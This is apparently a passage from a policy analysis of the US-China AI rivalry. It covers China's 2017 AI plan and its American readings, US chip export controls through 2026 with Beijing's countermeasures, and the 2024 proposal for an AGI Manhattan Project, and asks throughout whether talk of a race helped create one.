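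Military-civilian integration is one of the plan's six main tasks and takes up a single paragraph. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and war-gaming (literally "military deduction"). It also wanted civilian advances to reach the armed forces quickly. Defence comes up elsewhere in the plan, but much of the security material is about policing and "social stability" at home, including using AI to detect changes in the public's mood.

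Most of the plan is industrial and social policy. It covers farm machinery, logistics, household appliances, courts, care for the elderly, tax breaks and university degrees. The State Council gave companies the main role in choosing technologies and admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It encouraged foreign companies to open research centres in China and helped Chinese companies buy businesses abroad. It also promised to take part in the global governance of AI.

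In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the translators disagreed about what the plan meant. Rogier Creemers compared it to a Santa's list and thought it was a mistake to see it only as a Chinese ploy for world domination, though he still expected the government to spend real money on it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a declining science ministry trying to stay relevant. Kania stressed that China's leaders regarded innovation as a core part of international competition and that China might overtake the United States.

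### What Washington quoted and what it left out

American reporting quickly presented the plan as a challenge to the United States. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that China had declared it would catch up with American AI research by 2020. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, be better than America by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He added that the Chinese government had said so itself, but for 2025 the government had promised a world-leading level in only some technologies and applications.

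This reading of the plan also appears in academic work. Brown writes in *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics* that the plan "clearly states" a goal of surpassing the United States. The plan never names the United States, so this is an inference, though a fair one, since America was the leader.

Translation made some of the plan sound more or less competitive than it was. The phrase "the world's primary AI innovation center" suggests that there can be only one. But the Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can mean either "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the" center from "a" center. The same translators rendered *zhuyao* as "major" elsewhere in the plan, in "the world's major developed countries". The Chinese government's own English summary, reposted as *Chinese State Council Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), described the goal as becoming "a global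 innovation center". The plan is still ambitious with the softer wording, because its 2030 goals also include "world-leading levels" and occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

Another passage is milder in English than in Chinese. The translators wrote that developed countries were trying to "seize the initiative" in technological competition, but the original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses *zhudaoquan*, which is closer to "the dominant role". American readers therefore got a toned-down version of what Chinese planners thought other countries wanted.

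The plan mostly uses "swarm intelligence" to mean people collaborating over the internet. Pan called it "crowd intelligence" and gave Wikipedia as an example. The term is also easy to mistake for a reference to drones, especially in a list that includes autonomous unmanned systems.

Even careful analysts could make the plan sound more military by leaving words out. Allen writes that it identified AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrogging in national security, but in the full sentence the leapfrogging applies to the country's development in general. His footnote quotes the sentence with an ellipsis. The omitted words include "serve economic and social development", but also an aim to lead the world in new AI trends, so the cut removed some competitive language too.

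Allen had other evidence of military interest. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and heard a Chinese defence executive call growing military use of AI inevitable. He also found two new military research organisations, each with more than 100 research staff. Yet he thought American commentary on China's AI efforts was far from accurate, and he reported that Chinese officials were worried about an arms race. A paper from a government think tank had called for countries to avoid one, and it also summarised an earlier report by Allen. He doubted China's sincerity mainly because it had backed a UN ban on autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

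Other specialists argued that the alarm was exaggerated. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) criticised "unfounded reports" that China had already surpassed the United States, and argued that the government was taking advantage of a wave of private development. Ding's rough index of AI capability, based on hardware, data, research and the commercial sector, gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33.

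Chinese advisers had used the Sputnik story to explain why China felt behind. A post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, then used it to argue that America needed a Sputnik-style surge of its own. The post acknowledged that China was still behind overall, but judged Chinese dominance likely without a massive change in American policy.

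Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 and asked it, among other things, how the United States could keep its technological advantage. Schmidt became its chairman. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission took seriously a Chinese ambition to surpass the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. Its recommendations included:

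- doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year, to reach $32 billion in 2026
- making the military and intelligence agencies ready to use AI widely by 2025
- staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by coordinating export controls on advanced equipment with the Netherlands and Japan

The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it wanted talks with China and Russia about AI's effect on crises, and a commitment from both that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It drew its evidence from Chinese companies, researchers and military programmes as well as from China's plan. The proposal on chips targeted a weakness that the State Council had admitted in 2017, and chip controls followed in 2022.

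### Whether the talk made a difference

The four-link test gives little support to the claim that American race talk caused a race by influencing China. The White House reports were certainly known in China, but they mostly gave advice on research and the workforce. AlphaGo alarmed some Chinese officials, but it was a technical achievement rather than talk. The testimony of the two advisers and the late addition of AI to the megaprojects suggest that American achievements and plans changed Chinese decisions. But China already had an AI action plan, and its science policy had emphasised home-grown technology since 2006. The most likely American effect was to raise AI's priority and perhaps speed up a national plan that was coming anyway.

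A better candidate for a security dilemma is the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which sought to restore America's military edge through new technology. Ding reports that China's armed forces followed it closely and responded by investing more in AI. But the military programme itself probably triggered this response, without any need for speeches about an AI race.

The case that rhetoric mattered is stronger for the American response to China's plan. The plan did describe AI as a field of international competition, Americans read it as a threat, and the future chairman of the commission cited its timetable in public. But there is no evidence that the wording changed what the commission recommended. If the State Council had published the same targets and the same military paragraph without any language about competition, the headlines might have been calmer, but the commission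 would still have seen the money and the military research. The alarm also had little effect on the White House at first. Six months after the plan, American experts were complaining to the New York Times that the Trump administration had done little.

Washington and Beijing each read the other's basic goal correctly. China wanted to be among the leading countries in AI and to use it militarily, and Xi Jinping repeated the aim of world-leading AI at a meeting of the party leadership in October 2018. The United States wanted to keep its lead, as Beijing believed. The American errors were mostly about China's timetable, how far ahead China already was, and how centrally its government directed the work.

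But a state's ambition to lead in a technology is weak evidence of whether it is expansionist. A security seeker that feared dependence on a rival would also want to lead, and the State Council gave that kind of defensive reason. In the worked model, a statement that both types of state would make equally often shouldn't change anyone's trust. The military programmes are more informative, though a frightened state might start those as well. Brown tested the rivalry against four conditions for a security dilemma and concluded that it did not yet meet them but might later.

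Later scholarship puts more emphasis on the plan's domestic purpose. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that Beijing presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Tension with other great powers encouraged this, but much of the intended audience was domestic. Zeng warns that treating AI as a security matter could turn China inward and damage its AI industry.

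In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) say China's top leaders began paying close attention to AI in 2017. Since then, they argue, policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on the economy and how China rates its technology against others'. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's picture of a government following a fixed timetable for dominance. On their account, the United States still has a large influence on Chinese policy, because a government that judges itself by its relative position will react when the leading country moves further ahead.

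## American chip controls from 2022 to 2026 and China's response

In 2021 Schmidt's commission advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The Biden administration went further in the autumn of 2022 and tried to stop China from buying or making the most advanced chips. If American conduct has pushed China to race harder, chip controls are the most likely cause, because they cut Chinese AI developers off from chips they relied on. Beijing couldn't dismiss that as theatre for American voters, as it could a speech.

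### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the rule on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Gregory Allen divided it into four "chokeholds" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Without a licence, which officials would normally refuse:

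- exporters could not sell China any chip that performs at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more
- factories anywhere in the world that used American tools or software could not make such chips for Chinese designers
- Chinese-owned factories could not buy American equipment for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or advanced memory chips
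- Chinese toolmakers could not buy American components to build that equipment themselves

The first item restricted only chips that met both thresholds, because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Fast chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles, stayed on sale.

Companies soon found gaps in the controls. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the connections on its best chips to get under the limit. A year later the bureau closed such loopholes, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which lists foreign bodies that Americans need a licence to supply. In May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*,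 the bureau reminded exporters that they also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the overseas offices of Chinese companies.

### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the rule in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before it was issued (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously kept a "relative" advantage in key technologies, using a "sliding scale" on which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, America now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

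Under the sliding scale, China could expect to keep improving at a fixed distance behind the United States, because American companies could sell it older products as newer ones appeared. The United States could be satisfied with a two-generation lead even as China advanced. The new goal of the largest possible lead can never be satisfied, because any Chinese progress reduces the lead.

Sullivan also praised the controls that America and its allies had put on Russia that year. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, and that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. He wasn't talking about China in that passage, but a Chinese official who read it after 7 October could reasonably have thought he was.

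Nvidia and its competitor AMD had already disclosed on 1 September that the government was restricting their sales to China, so Sullivan's speech described a policy already under way. If the speech did any separate damage, it did so by influencing how Beijing interpreted the rule. The administration also offered a gentler description, and Beijing had to decide which one to believe. *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023) quotes Sullivan's phrase "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies that matter for security.

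Beliefs about a race did influence the rule. Its legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited as one of its reasons that China had "announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030", a goal from the State Council's 2017 plan. But most of the reasons were military: China's nuclear build-up, hypersonic missiles, autonomous weapons and use of computing to plan operations. Another was China's surveillance of its own citizens. Officials would still have had grounds for a strict rule if they had never read the 2017 plan.

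### How a defensive control can look like containment

A chip control protects the United States only by denying technology to China, so any version of it would worry Beijing. A navy, by contrast, protects its owner and threatens the neighbours only as a side effect. The scope of a control still matters, and the October rule covered the whole country.

The bureau made the rule so wide because it couldn't separate military buyers from civilian ones. It wrote that military-civil fusion, the integration policy that the 2017 plan had promoted, made restricted uses harder to identify. Narrower controls had already failed. Allen recounts that the Obama administration stopped Intel in 2015 from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the National University of Defense Technology kept building world-class supercomputers with the banned chips, which shell companies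 bought for it.

The United States couldn't tell a hospital's computers from a missile designer's, so it restricted both. This is the problem in the upper row of Jervis's table. To China, a rule that stops civilian companies from buying chips looks much like an attempt to hold back its economy.

The limits on chipmaking equipment are harder to present as purely defensive. Allen wrote that the administration was no longer content to stay two generations ahead and was trying to push Chinese technology below its existing level. He thought it wanted to shut down the 14-nanometre production line at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Although he explained the policy's logic with some sympathy, he called it "strangling with an intent to kill". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* later described the sequence of controls as an attempt to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac".

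Later American measures made it easier to read the controls as hostile. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the stated goal of the December 2024 rules was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei risked breaking American law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that the penalties included imprisonment.

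None of this proves that the United States was expansionist. A state seeking only security might have written the same rules because it feared Chinese military AI. Whatever the American motives were, China had reason to make its own chips because it had lost a vital supplier. Its drive for self-reliance is therefore poor evidence of a misunderstanding, and it fits what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma at least as well.

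### What Beijing said and did

On 6 March 2023, five months after the rule, Xi Jinping told Chinese industry leaders that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The Associated Press story *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'* (McDonald, 2023) described this as an accusation of trying to isolate China and hold back its development. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he made the remark while urging private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant.

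Xi's speech is good evidence that China's leaders saw American policy as a threat and used that view to justify self-reliance, but it doesn't prove that chip controls created the fear. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, point out that naming the United States was unusual for Xi, but that his pessimism was not. He was also explaining China's recent difficulties to businesspeople, which gave him a reason to blame foreign hostility.

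China's most visible countermeasures involved minerals. It is the dominant supplier of several needed to make chips and military equipment, providing 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
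| **July 2023** | The Netherlands had just announced limits on chipmaking tools | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium from 1 August |
| **October 2023** | Update to the 2022 rule, 17 October | Licences for graphite exports, announced 20 October |
| **December 2024** | New chip rules, 2 December | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, 3 December |
| **April 2025** | Worldwide tariffs, 2 April | Licences for exports of seven rare earths, 4 April |
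| **Autumn 2025** | "Affiliates Rule", 29 September | Much wider rare-earth controls, 9 October |
| **November 2025** | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | October rare-earth controls and minerals ban suspended |

The December 2024 ban is the clearest reaction to chip controls, since it came one day after the American rules. The October 2025 controls also look like a response to an American measure, the Affiliates Rule, which had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, each government later suspended its own measure in exchange for the other doing the same. The rare-earth licences of April 2025 fit this pattern less well because they followed tariffs.

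Withholding gallium from American factories doesn't bring China any closer to advanced AI. China's mineral controls punished the United States and gave China something to bargain with, so they are evidence of a spiral of economic retaliation. Evidence that chip controls made China race harder would have to come from its spending and purchasing, where the cause is harder to identify.

### What China would probably have done anyway

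In May 2024 the Chinese government and state banks set up the third national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two funds combined. But the state was already spending heavily on chips before the American controls of October 2022. It had set up the first fund in 2014 and a larger second one in 2019. The controls may account for some of the increase in 2024, but we can't tell how much from the amount alone.

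Some Chinese responses to American policy began before the October rule. Huawei announced a plan earlier in 2022 to rely on an all-Chinese supply chain, because previous American restrictions had crippled HiSilicon, its chip design business. Chinese factories had also been stockpiling foreign equipment because they expected the United States to stop selling it. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that Huawei was getting about $30 billion in state support to build chip factories.

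The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese customers more than the state's. Allen cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022. A large part of its advantage was CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, because anyone who switched supplier had to replace years of work. Chinese companies had little reason to switch to a worse chip. The state could pay for factories, but making private companies want their chips was much harder. After October 2022, Chinese chip designers had customers who could no longer buy the best American products.

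### Turning Nvidia away

In 2025 the Chinese government began discouraging purchases of chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip that the company had weakened to comply with the controls. At the end of the month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia about possible "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

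Remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have been part of the reason Chinese regulators moved against the H20. When sales of the chip resumed, he said on television that China wasn't getting America's best chips, or even its third best, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found this insulting and that regulators had acted in response.

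This episode is the closest the history of chip controls comes to showing a direct effect of rhetoric. Lutnick was defending a concession, but his explanation made it look like a trap. If the report is right, Chinese officials changed their conduct because of his remark. It is less clear whether they would have done so anyway. They had an industrial reason to send customers to Huawei, and they had spent three years learning the risks of depending on American chips. In early 2026, the bureau began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, as set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and Chinese officials were again reluctant, telling companies to buy the chip only when necessary. Lutnick's remark seems more likely to have affected the timing of China's response than its direction.

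Chinese developers still needed Nvidia's chips even though officials discouraged their use. While officials kept the chips out of data centres in China, AI companies were renting them in other countries.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. (The US government now asserts that some of these arrangements were never lawful, a claim that lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider contestable.) The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to end this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

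- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant" amount of computing power.
- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

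The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the bureau counts linked data centres together.

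The bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing controls. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the White House's new vocabulary throughout, calling the products "super intelligence (SI) chips". Someone in Beijing who took the term literally would conclude that America was denying China the means to build superintelligence, although the rule also applies to much more ordinary computing.

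China responded within a day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

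On 24 November 2026, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban. The suspension was due to end three days later, and as The Straits Times points out, Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 within a day of a new set of chip rules, but it responded to the sweeping new rule of November 2026 with a warning and the extension.

Beijing had gained reasons for patience in the intervening two years. It had a trade truce to protect, Xi had just hosted Trump in Shenzhen, and he faces a party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided. His interpretation is generous, perhaps too generous, because the bureau had announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the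 president's advisory staff, wrote and directed the rule.

Trump may have offset some of the damage himself by lobbying Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, its recently departed chief executive and a prominent supporter of chip sales to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that the Chinese found this "very reassuring". There is no evidence that Huang's return caused the extension, and Wilder thought China had probably planned it earlier. Still, China did not immediately retaliate against hawkish policy while relations between the leaders were good.

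In August 2026 China answered other American restrictions on its companies with tighter export controls on drones and a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further. Beijing may also have decided that its best answer to the rule was to make more chips, in which case the results would take longer to appear.

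### Whether the controls backfired

Defenders of the controls can accept nearly everything above about Chinese resentment. In their view, China was going to build military AI whatever Washington did, and limiting its computing power would reduce the danger more than avoiding resentment would. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese military buyers had openly asked for American chips in procurement records. At the time, American companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres. A Time article argued that to prevent a military AI revolution in China, the United States had to block both chip sales and China's ability to make its own chips.

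The worked model suggests a further argument for the controls. If controls slow the rival so much that restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, and nothing else changes, the trust needed for restraint falls from 67% to 50%, because a country with a secure lead risks less by being careful. But this helps only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. A weakened rival is also easier to beat, which makes racing more tempting.

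Critics reply that the controls gave America a temporary advantage but helped China's chip industry become a permanent competitor. In an early version of this argument, Allen said in October 2022 that Chinese designers couldn't match Nvidia without more customers, and couldn't attract more customers without matching Nvidia. Blocking Nvidia's sales would send those customers to Chinese designers. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, has since argued that the controls pushed Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and their customers to work together in ways the government had struggled to achieve through its plans.

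Allen thought the reasoning was sound but incomplete. He argued that new customers would be of little use to Chinese designers if no factory could make their chips, which was why the administration had also restricted chipmaking equipment. His argument depended on those restrictions remaining effective.

The controls have held well enough to leave China short of AI chips. An American export control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, so output was growing quickly from a low base. Yet China was not expected to be self-reliant soon. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another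 7% from smuggled chips.

Reports about Chinese laboratories after the rule also describe a shortage. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies, who said Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The new rule could delay the release until 2027. Moonshot, another leading developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Information describes the companies' prospects as dire in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

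Chips explain only part of Z.AI's delay, however. One source attributed some of it to American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI also gave the critics some evidence when it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models about three to four times as large. Developers who are short of chips have a strong reason to find such savings.

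The strongest version of the backfire claim, that China no longer needs American chips, is wrong for now. A weaker version, that China will stop needing them sooner because of the controls, is plausible and compatible with the defenders' claim that China has less computing power today than it would have had. The disagreement is largely about time. Suppose the controls set China back three years but let it catch up completely in ten. They would look like a success to someone who expects the next three years of AI to decide the balance of power, and like a mistake to someone who expects a long competition in which chips get steadily better. People who believe in a race with an early and final winner therefore have more reason to support the controls, which in turn give Beijing a reason to believe in the race.

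## The 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project and its reception in China

Chip controls took chips away from Chinese companies, so it is hard to tell how much of China's reaction was to the speeches that accompanied the controls. A proposal from November 2024 comes closer to showing the effect of words alone. An American commission publicly recommended that Congress race for AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress did not create the programme, so Chinese officials could read the proposal but had no American programme to match.

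China's response is imperfect evidence of the proposal's effect, because other American actions would have pushed China in the same direction. Washington tightened chip controls within weeks of the proposal, and American companies kept building data centres. If China had started a race for AGI, no one could have attributed it to the commission. The absence of a race would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that talk of a race failed to start one even with these added pressures.

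### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

The idea of a national effort already had a well-known advocate. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China does. (He is also an AI investor, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out.)

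Aschenbrenner starts with military power, arguing that superintelligence would give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists, who might make a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thinks the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons.

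He then argues that China could compete, even though its models in 2024 were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. It could make 7-nanometre chips, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal American methods, because the laboratories' security was poor.

The last part of the argument is that a longer lead leaves more time for safety. With a two-year lead rather than a two-month one, a country could, for example, pause for six months to make sure it can control its systems. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful, because any government that understood the dangers of superintelligence would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty. In terms of the worked model, he thinks the prize for racing alone is so large that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

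However, he never says that China was racing in 2024. He writes about what it will do "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), and expects extraordinary efforts once that happens. This is awkward for his argument, because if China was not yet focused on AGI, America's lead was safest while that remained true, and a public campaign for a national AGI project could alert China to its importance.

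Aschenbrenner expects AI progress itself to alert China to the importance of AGI, as AI starts to automate software engineering, revenues grow rapidly and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. If he is right, American speeches make little difference, because Beijing can see the products and the construction. This is a serious alternative to the self-fulfilling account. AlphaGo is a precedent, since it alarmed Chinese officials without any speeches by politicians.

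Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's argument. He seems to assume that China would not attack before America finished building superintelligence. He also assumes that Washington could then impose safety rules on Beijing, or disarm it, without unacceptable consequences. And he assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims. This last objection seems the most damaging, since a lead improves safety only if the government that holds it is willing to use it for that purpose.

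### What the commission recommended and what it knew

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the risks of the relationship with China. The first recommendation in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* of its 2024 annual report is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund the program and let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which gives a project's orders priority over other customers'.

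The commission left much of the design to others. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the executive branch would have to work out the contracts. He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. His argument is about where the technology is going, and it would hold even if China had no AGI programme.

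Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made a much stronger claim, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely concluded that the report contained no evidence for this. The nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that America race for it.

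The chapter does contain evidence that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily to do so. It cites an estimate that state-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and it describes Chinese military interest in autonomous systems, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". It also reports that about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models.

Much of the chapter's other evidence suggests that China was not racing to build AGI. Engineers and industry insiders told the New York Times in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. The head of Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, complained that the country had too many models and was wasting computing power on them. The internet regulator required companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to ensure their answers were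 politically safe. A government that wanted AGI above all else would presumably have pooled the computing power and relaxed the censorship.

The commission also reported that China's leaders wanted self-sufficiency partly because they saw the world as increasingly hostile, and that American export controls had spurred China's chip industry to develop faster. Its recommendation of an American crash programme nevertheless includes no discussion of how China might respond.

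Some of Lovely's other criticisms concern basic errors, including references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model". These errors are embarrassing but have no bearing on whether China was racing. The definition of AGI is a bigger problem. It requires systems that are "as good as or better than" people and also systems that surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", and a country can't easily plan a race toward such an unclear goal.

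Lovely's own evidence about China was thin as well. He relied heavily on the State Council's 2017 plan, whose industrial targets he thought too modest for a government that expected AGI. But the plan was seven years old by then, and Chinese thinking could have changed after ChatGPT. Lovely, however, claimed only that nobody had shown that China was racing.

He later added a reply from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who summarised what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China. According to this account, China had no Manhattan Project and little interest in one. People were confident that China could let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and make most of the money. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious motive to play down its ambitions, but the account is a second-hand report of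 private conversations in 2024.

Gwern also asked what America would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year or two before its rivals, every other government would know that AGI was possible and have an urgent reason to build its own. On that view, a successful American programme would provoke them far more than the proposal for one.

### What Washington launched instead

A year after the commission's report, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that compared a new AI programme to the Manhattan Project. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo programme, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). But the programme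 is quite different from the one the commission wanted.

| | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Acquire AGI | Use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials |
| **Who does the work** | Mainly AI, cloud and data-centre companies under government contracts | The Energy Department and its national laboratories, with companies and universities as partners |
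| **Money** | New multiyear funding from Congress | Depends on what Congress appropriates |
| **Priority over other buyers** | Yes, through a DX rating | None in the order |
| **Foreign involvement** | None mentioned | Officials are to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration |

The Genesis order mentions neither AGI nor China. It directs the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers into one platform, train specialised scientific models on them, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. The goal, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American research.

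The order repeats the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project but does not adopt the AGI project the commission proposed. It describes a science programme with deadlines for cataloguing datasets, though it also promises to strengthen national security, and an AI platform built for science could still help with weapons. A Chinese analyst who read only the opening paragraph might have concluded that the AGI race had begun.

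### How Chinese readers understood race language

By 2026, Chinese scholars, officials and state media were criticising American talk of an AI race. Some of this criticism is analysis and some is diplomatic messaging, and the difference matters for working out what Beijing believes.

The most analytical piece is Xiao Qian's *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao argues that race language leads policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive, and that it makes cooperation hard to justify at home because working with the other side looks like giving up an advantage.

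Xiao's most original point is that race talk could lead governments to mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. An AI system might fail because of bad data or an unexpected interaction with another system, and AI works so fast that governments would have little time to find out the cause. If they already saw each other as opponents in a race, they would be more likely to assume an attack. Race talk could then cause a crisis even if it hadn't changed either country's spending on AI.

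This is a careful statement of the second link in the test, how a rival interprets what it hears, and Xiao applies it to both countries. But the paper gives no example of American race language changing a decision in Beijing, so it supports the mechanism without proving the effect.

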